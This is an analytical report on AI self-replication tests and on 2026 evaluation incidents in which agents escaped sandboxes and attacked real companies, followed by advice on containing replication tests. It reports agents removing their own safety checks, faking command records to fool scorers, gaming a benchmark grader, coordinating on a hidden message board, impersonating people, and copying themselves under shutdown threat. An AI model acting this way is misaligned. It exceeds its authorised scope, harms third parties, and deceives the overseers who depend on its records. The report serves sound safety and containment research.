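In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems could copy themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that the systems used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both much weaker than the leading models of the day. The systems could also copy themselves to avoid being shut down or to start a chain of copies.

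By March 2025, Pan and colleagues, from the same Fudan group, had tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. They said they had followed the protocol that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used when rating the risk from their own models as minimal. The harness may explain part of the difference in results. Air and colleagues attribute a 32-billion-parameter model's 70% success rate to a simple harness. They also point out that the Fudan agents had direct access to the target machine, so the Fudan tests measured copying without a break-in.

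In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added a break-in to the replication test. Each run used two containers, isolated environments that share the core of one operating system. One held the agent, the model's weights and the harness. The other held a web application with one planted security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the second container, copy the weights there (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model) and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

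The best-known result is a rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart:

| Model | Released | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy | Working copies, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |

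The later models did better because they were better at the ordinary engineering that follows a break-in, such as moving very large files and getting a model to start, not because they were better at hacking. Opus 4 already took over the target in all 36 of its runs, but it produced a working copy in only two. A test of intrusion alone would have shown no difference between the three models.

Air and colleagues also gave the Claude models the public weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead of their own, which are on Anthropic's servers. They did the same with OpenAI's models. GPT-5 (August 2025) never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 (March 2026) succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. It refused more than half, so its success rate across all runs was 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense when estimating what a model could do for someone who gets around them, which Air and colleagues found could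 often be done by rewording the request. The 15% figure is a better guide to what happens when someone simply asks.

The Qwen models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one graphics processor that rents for a dollar or two an hour, also reached 33%.

Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by saving the state of a successful copy and setting it against a new target. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first generation, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Because each generation started from a saved success, the chance of all three succeeding in an unbroken run would be the product of these rates, roughly one in a thousand.

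The chain across three continents used the better model, Qwen3.6-27B, and no saved states. If each hop succeeds 33% of the time, three hops in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The one chain that Air and colleagues describe therefore proves that an agent can complete such a chain, but gives little indication of how often it would.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published a test in June 2026 that was closer to a real outbreak. They built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and small devices. They planted flaws of kinds that real attackers use, three of which had become public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm received public advisories about those three and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

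The model was an unnamed one with public weights, small enough for a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs the team started one agent and left it alone for seven days. On average the worm

- correctly identified the flaws on 31.3 machines;
- gained full control of 23.1;
- put a working agent on 20.4.

The copying continued for up to seven generations. Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote, but other copies kept retrying the same machines. The copies needed about five days to take over half the network, so a human team would have had time to respond.

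Once the worm controlled a machine, copying succeeded 88% of the time. The team had found that the model could not copy the worm reliably by itself, so they gave the agent special tools that packaged its code and launched the copy.

The 20.4 machines also did not run their own models. Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so every agent sent its queries to a shared pool of processors. By Pan and colleagues' definition these copies were not separate, because turning off the pool would have stopped them all. Guan's team separately tested whether an agent given the passwords could get a model running on a new machine and launch a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

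*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it could work unnoticed. That seems right, since nobody was defending the network and the worm didn't try to hide.

### Copying that nobody requested

In the tests at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto, researchers told the agent to replicate or built it for that purpose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* whether agents would replicate without being told to. They worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had argued in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that the danger comes from an agent's own decision to copy itself.

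The agents ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that runs copies of a program across a group of machines and lets an administrator change the number of copies with one command. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 configurations of 18 models, ten times each, in two situations. In one, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. In the other, an automatic process was gradually shutting down the agent's service, and the agent had to keep it available.

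The main measure was "overuse", the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. Zhang and colleagues reported that over half the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. In the overload test, Qwen 2.5 72B made excess copies in every trial and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. Under the threat of termination, Claude Sonnet 4 made excess copies in 90% of trials and Qwen in none.

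The behavior in these results is milder than the word "replication" suggests. Adding copies is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and the agents had permission to use the command. Three copies were enough, but the instructions did not mention a limit, so an agent that made five may only have been cautious. With the commercial models, a copy consisted of the harness and its settings, while the model stayed on the company's server.

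The termination test comes closer to the original worry, because an agent could fully succeed only by setting up a new service outside the one that was shutting down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten trials. But the agent was told to keep the service available, so the test cannot show whether it was trying to survive or following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials under this ban, down from nine without it. When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown, it copied itself in three. They took this as a sign that survival pressure can override a rule, but one extra trial in ten is very weak evidence for that. They also wrote that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, but their own results show Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials.

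The study shows that success rates are a poor guide to behaviour. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every overload trial, but only one of them made more copies than needed.

### The latest results

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2, which has public weights, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate.

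The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the main test, in which eight cloud machines behind a firewall imitated cheap Android devices. GLM-5.2 got copies onto all eight in four of five trials. The devices had an open connection that required no login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The copies were of a smaller model with eight billion parameters, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report. The same report says that letting each generation pass on notes about what had gone wrong raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%.

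The leading models at the end of 2026 are stronger than GLM-5.2, so it is safest to assume they can replicate under conditions this easy. It is less clear how they would do against harder targets, and developers have less reason than before to publish a figure. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

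### Are the tests too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said Zhou and Freeman's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. Similar complaints apply to most earlier tests, in which the targets were weak, the weights were already in place and the hardware was free. The usual reply is that each of these gaps is shrinking, which is a stronger argument for some gaps than for others.

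The targets were weak. Air and colleagues' undefended web applications held login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. But weak targets cannot explain the rise from 6% to 81%, because Opus 4 broke into the same target every time. Guan and colleagues used more realistic targets, running real software with documented flaws. They did not test how a worm would fare on a network where most machines are secure, because every machine on theirs had at least one flaw and could reach every other.

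Supplying the weights in a test matters less for a public model, which can download its own, than for a secret one, where stealing them is the hardest part of replicating. An agent that spreads copies of Qwen has released a replicator, which is bad in itself, but the copies are only as capable as Qwen. The gap here is narrowing mainly because public models are improving, and much less because anyone has shown a leading model stealing its own weights from a well-guarded server.

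The evidence for the reply is strongest on hardware. The first models to complete Air and colleagues' test needed two expensive graphics processors, and later ones needed only one. Zhou and Freeman ran a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm queried its model hundreds of times for each machine it attacked, so a replicator running on television boxes would be extremely slow, though there are a great many boxes it could use.

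The reply is weak because different experiments narrowed different gaps. The Toronto worm faced varied targets, but in the main runs it used borrowed computing power. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights across three continents, but someone had directed it to machines that were easy to break into and had the right processors. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test that step. A replicator in the wild would have to do all of this together, and small models still have trouble combining steps.

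I would not take much comfort from this, because the missing demonstration is one that a responsible researcher cannot give.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they considered, Fudan's and RepliBench, had conflicting results. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating was out of date when it appeared. Their more lasting point is that responsible research may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. A fully realistic replication test would mean releasing an agent onto machines whose owners had not agreed to it, as Morris did with his worm.

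### What the papers disclose about containment

The published accounts differ far more in their descriptions of containment than in their descriptions of results:

| Test | Boundary described | How the run could be stopped | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, containers | A private network joining each pair of containers | No method given | Rules for outgoing traffic |
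| Air and colleagues, four rented machines | A prompt and an address entry that led to one target at a time | The researchers ended it after three hops | What would have blocked an attack on any other address |
| Zhang and colleagues | An "isolated, and containerized cloud environment" | No method given | Network rules, a cap on copies, clean-up |
| Guan and colleagues | Four layers, enforced mainly from outside the virtual machines | The researchers interrupted agents by hand in one run | Any test of the layers by outsiders |

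Zhang and colleagues discussed containment in only one sentence, in their ethics statement. That sentence does not make clear whether the agents could reach the internet. This is worth knowing even when a team believes its network is closed, since a misunderstanding about internet access let Anthropic's models reach real systems in 2026, as Axios reported.

Air and colleagues called their container network isolated, but some agents downloaded weights from Hugging Face during the runs, so "isolated" evidently did not mean cut off from the internet. Guan and colleagues rejected containers for their worm because containers share the core of the operating system, and a flaw in it can let a program out.

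The chain on rented machines had even less containment. The machines had public internet addresses, and the agent gained full control of each one, so it could have changed the entry that specified its next target. Based on the published description, the experiment was close to uncontained, although all the intended targets were part of it. The design did limit growth, because each copy had one target and there was no fourth target, so the reproduction number could not exceed 1 as long as the agent followed the prompt. The agent would also have had trouble finding other machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough. Both are good reasons to think the risk was low, but only the limits in the design were a precaution.

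### Safeguards that the agent rewrote

Guan and colleagues started from the principle that nothing an agent can change should be part of its containment. The agent was supposed to gain full control of the virtual machines, so they put the main barriers on the computers that ran those machines:

1. A firewall dropped all traffic leaving the virtual machines except a few permitted kinds.
2. When an agent tried to download software, a local server answered with files that the team had saved before the run. The agent appeared to have an internet connection but did not.
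3. The laboratory's servers could not send traffic to the internet either, in case something slipped past the first two layers.
4. Each new copy had to get a launch permit from a service that checked whether it was inside the laboratory.

The permit was meant to prevent an accidental release, such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop. It could not stop a determined agent, because some of the checks were in the worm's own code. A separate program monitored the barriers and refused permits if any barrier failed.

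The runs showed why the principle was needed. The team had put a list of forbidden addresses in the worm's code as an extra precaution, but the agent sometimes deleted the address it was about to attack. In early runs, a bug in the permit check stopped copies from starting on certain systems. The parent agent read the error message, found the check and removed it. Nobody had told the agent to make either change. It removed these limits because they blocked its task, whereas a PARC worm could lose a limit only through a random fault. The outer barriers held, and the team reported no breach.

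After each run, Guan and colleagues also inspected every machine from outside to see what was on it. They did not rely on the worm's own records, because a copy could alter those too.

The researchers' worst mistake was accidentally packing a file with the test network's administrator passwords into the worm in one run. The agent found the passwords, shared them with the other copies, and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers interrupted the agents by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. Tom Duff's cure had similarly missed one machine at Bell Laboratories. The passwords worked only inside the test network, so the mistake spoiled just one run, which the researchers left out of their results.

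Shutting off the shared pool of processors that ran the model could have stopped every copy, because an agent cannot do anything new without a model. Guan and colleagues do not say whether they considered this. It would also have interrupted any other runs in progress, which may be why they targeted the agents one at a time. This method would not have worked on a worm that carried its own model.

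The team was also unusually open about the remaining weaknesses. A review after the experiments found that a virtual machine could have sent one-way messages to a few services on its host by giving a false return address. The most realistic tests used real graphics processors and gave the virtual machines direct access to hardware, which weakened the boundary. All of the layers also depended on the software that ran the virtual machines having no flaw that the agent could find. Guan and colleagues considered this a safe assumption for their small model, which had succeeded only against ordinary programs, but it is less safe for a stronger model.

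### Releasing the code

Air and colleagues published their prompts, set-up scripts and records of the runs. Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code and parts of its design, consulted their university, informed the Canadian government before publication, and are arranging access for vetted researchers. They plan to release only the test network.

Air and colleagues used publicly available, general-purpose harnesses against deliberately vulnerable applications. Guan and colleagues built a harness that made a small public model much better at attacking real software, and they withheld it because publishing it would have made that improvement available to anyone. As a result, outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment or check how well the containment worked.

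## AI evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

The barriers around the Toronto worm held. In several other AI tests in 2026, a barrier failed or was missing, and agents broke into companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

The evaluations that reached real systems in 2026 mainly tested hacking skill, not replication. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that no model copied itself out. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists what the company's agents took and does not mention model weights, though it does not explicitly rule out their theft. The failures are still relevant to replication tests, which use the same kind of environment, where an agent with a command line works in a sandbox and tries to break into another machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *RepliBench*, also ran one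 of the tests that went wrong.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents in different sandboxes could fetch software packages from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. The agents found flaws in the server that its maker had not known about.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server, asking other agents for a missing file |
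| 26 May | Agents gain unintended internet access; around this time an OpenAI team sees signs of it |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents, but they let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the server, and it fails |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers the agents' administrator access and rebuilds the server |
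| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

OpenAI had the information to act much earlier. The responders on 27 June had already linked the activity to a hacking test and an improvised message board on the server, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. They treated the outage as a security problem with one server, closed the known route to administrator rights, and restarted the tests. The repairs stopped three attempts to get online on 6 July. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed.

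The agents ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The company stopped the intrusion itself and contacted the FBI before anyone knew who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

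Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside the company's own network, where agents were now attacking a research cluster. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of the cluster.

The closest thing to self-spreading code in the incident was a small control program that an agent installed on Hugging Face's servers. It collected new commands every five seconds, much as a bot does. The models giving the commands still ran on OpenAI's computers, so the program was not a separate copy in Pan and colleagues' sense.

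### The message board

The agents could leave notes for one another because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package server, so at first they did not need to exploit a security flaw. They then used these notes to share ways of getting online, so a method found in one sandbox became available in the others.

Rebuilding the server in July erased the board, but agents started a new one on 8 July that stored messages differently. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an unreleased research model, during the weeks when the first board and the internet access were working. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings and using improvised channels, which reinforced both habits, and wiping the server did not remove them.

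In a second recurrence, on 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. This was closer to the outbreak that Tom Duff's colleagues blamed on infected backups. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

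Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public with safeguards that the tests left out. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

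OpenAI had launched all the agents, and none created another, but the behaviour spread from agent to agent. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the rest. A test that runs one agent at a time would not have revealed this behaviour.

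### The 198 unsolved tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

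Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. But ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which means many agents probably had no legitimate way to succeed. The agents also had very large reasoning budgets and rarely gave up. OpenAI found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they searched for clues about that check, which led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

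OpenAI (2026) initially said that the models broke in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how to fool the scorer was the more important motive. Securing the solutions would therefore not have removed the models' main reason for attacking.

### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers.

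The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. No model had to break through a barrier, so these were accidental releases.

Each model had to find a flag on a fictional company's network, and each responded differently to signs that its targets were real:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke into that company's systems. Its written reasoning recognised each time that the company was real, but it carried on.
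- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model wrote early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. One reason it gave was that the computers' clocks said 2026.
- *An unreleased research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

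The Mythos 5 run also bears on replication because it involved the kind of sign-up checks that had held models back in *RepliBench*. Mythos 5 needed a phone number for an account with a software registry. It failed to get money for one, but eventually found a route that did not require a number. The account was free, and renting a powerful computer would be harder, but no researcher had set up the obstacles to be easy.

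A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The July review had missed it because its search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's alignment assessment, published in early September, describes a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

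### Intended internet access at AISI

AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, and because agents needed to download tools. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems but left them largely free to act on everyone else's. For outsiders, this was close to an uncontained experiment, although nobody intended the agents to attack them.

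AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Nine of the ten were runs with Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Separate sandboxes had again failed to keep agents apart, this time because the agents could all reach the same website.

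The agents' instructions did not forbid any of this. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think no solution existed within the rules. However, AISI noted that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. By then OpenAI had announced that its agents had attacked a real company during a hacking test, and Anthropic had stopped its own tests. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

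### Meta and Moonshot

On 5 August Meta confirmed a similar incident. Its spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular denied that the model had escaped a sandbox and called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The same fault had therefore affected two of Irregular's customers, and neither had caught it before their models reached real companies' systems.

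The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is less clear. The research firm Frontier Security said that K3 had bypassed a sandbox and reached information outside the test. Moonshot did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The sandbox used Inspect, AISI's free testing software. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier had not intentionally enabled internet access, while AISI said that users are responsible for configuring the tool. If AISI is right, K3 used an opening that its testers had overlooked, just as Irregular's customers had overlooked one.

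K3's weights are public, so nobody can withdraw the model. OpenAI could encrypt its research model's weights and take it out of use.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published enough detail for a comparison:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared server | A partner's environment had an open connection | AISI allowed internet access and set few limits on its use |
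| Time until the tests stopped | 54 days from the first unintended access | About three months from the earliest of the first three incidents; the fourth surfaced after about seven | About three days |
| Who noticed | An internal team and security staff saw early signs; Hugging Face caught its own intruder | Anthropic, rereading old transcripts | AISI's security staff |
| Harm to outsiders | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Break-ins at several organisations, copied data and deleted records | None found |

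AISI was quickest because its security staff monitored traffic leaving the building's research systems. It was also partly lucky, because the alert came when an agent sent data through an anonymity network, which stands out. The agent could have done much of the same harm with ordinary web requests. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

None of the three organisations caught the problem through a monitor built to watch that test as it ran. The victims did not reliably notice the intrusions either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed theirs. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had said nothing in July.

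Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents because it had kept the transcripts, but transcripts may not always be enough. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they studied contained faked records of commands, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples they found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. Because an agent's records can be false, Guan and colleagues had inspected their machines from outside.

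According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. That is unlikely for the largest incident, because Hugging Face discovered and reported it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved.

### Faulty environments or misaligned models

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test environment was more at fault than the model's aims or judgment. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had said the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, because one vendor built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents.

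This argument is strong for the Irregular cases. Closing one connection would have prevented all of them, and the models had been ordered to attack and told something false about where they were.

Anthropic changed its view after experimenting with the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the run's history were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

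Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July was that the research model had stopped on its own. When researchers reran it from the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents at OpenAI recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, so a false belief cannot explain what happened. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. A few refused, and some tried to stop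 the transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study, and they could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than their finding that many agents knew they were out of bounds, which rests on the agents' own words.

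The operational explanation is enough to show how the Irregular incidents could have been prevented, but not how the other two could have been. OpenAI had a barrier, and the agents broke through it by persisting. AISI had deliberately left a route open and was relying on its models to behave well. A better-behaved model would have made all of these mistakes less harmful, but nobody testing an unfamiliar model can know beforehand that it will behave well.

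### What the organisations changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment and required sandboxes there to run in virtual machines. It is adding two separate layers of network isolation, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

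Under a new rule, responders should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This change addresses the missed warnings most directly. It reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

The alerts are to come from a second model that reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI said that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI had refined its monitoring with hindsight. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A different monitor, which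 blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic paused outside testing of unreleased models and resumed it under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. For organisations that test such models with reduced safeguards,

- the sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation;
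- the model under test first tries to break out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox;
- testers confirm that each task has a solution;
- the instructions state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment;
- a monitor watches the run and ends it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The fourth condition is easy to meet and corrects a specific mistake. An agent that reads "you do not have internet access" and then finds a working connection has some reason to think the connection is fake. An order not to use the internet, however, still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

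Newer models may also need less restraint, though they still sometimes cause harm in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

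AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, as GQ's researchers did for each path they opened to malware. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its hacking tests, and checking that tasks are solvable. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Irregular promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Meta said it was investigating. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's containment was adequate and asked how the company decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test.

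Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and AISI said it intended to arrange one too. Anthropic's agreement is broader than OpenAI's was. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

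## Planning the containment of an AI replication test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can copy itself to a second server. The model runs on its developer's computers, and the evaluator uses it through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. The evaluator has two servers, each with one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and enough staff to watch a run during working hours. Nearly every available precaution has a precedent in the older experiments, but some work better on an AI agent than on a virus, and others hardly work.

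### Whether component tasks are enough

Fred Cohen used records of program sharing to estimate how far a virus would spread, without putting a virus on the machine. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to test the steps of replication separately, as Black and colleagues did in *RepliBench*. Here the model has to take control of the second server, move the weights there, start the copy and get an answer from it. It attempts each step 20 times, and before each attempt staff set up whatever the earlier steps should have produced.

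If the model fails all 20 attempts at any one step, the evaluator can stop. A model with a 14% chance of success at that step would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 14%, and the whole sequence is unlikely to succeed more often than its hardest step.

Successes are harder to interpret than failures. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 started the model software in 70% of the runs it did not refuse, but only 16% ended with a copy that answered. Testing only the first three steps would have made it look far more capable than it was. For AI models, Cohen's method is therefore much more useful for ruling out replication than for confirming it. If a model completes all four steps at least sometimes, the evaluator has a reason to do a full run.

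### Stand-in weights

The model's real weights can stay outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues had the Claude models copy a public Qwen model, and the evaluator can do the same with Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights take up about 54 gigabytes. If a copy got out, it would be a model that anyone could already download.

In a replication test, the new model can copy the weights of a public model instead of its own. Antivirus companies similarly used the harmless EICAR test file in place of a real virus, but the stand-in weights are a much better substitute, because copying a public model of realistic size tests the transfer, the installation and the hardware. The test does not show whether the new model could steal its own weights, which depends on the developer's security. The developer can test that separately with a dummy file.

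A file of random weights in the same format would be safer still, because a copy made from it would produce only gibberish. But an agent that checks its work would notice, might decide that the file was damaged, and could search for a working one. Random weights are therefore best kept for rehearsals and component tasks.

Stand-in weights don't help against a copy that has no weights, like the ones commercial models made in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Such a copy starts quickly, is small enough to leave by almost any route a virus could use, and works as long as it has a valid API key.

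### The machines and the network

METR runs its evaluations with software called Hawk. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk's strict setting puts a barrier between the sandbox and the core of the host's operating system, but none of the available barriers can give the sandbox access to a graphics processor. A program that needs a graphics processor therefore has to run in an ordinary container. METR advises compensating for the weaker isolation with no internet access, closer monitoring and human approval, or using dedicated machines if the task also runs untrusted code.

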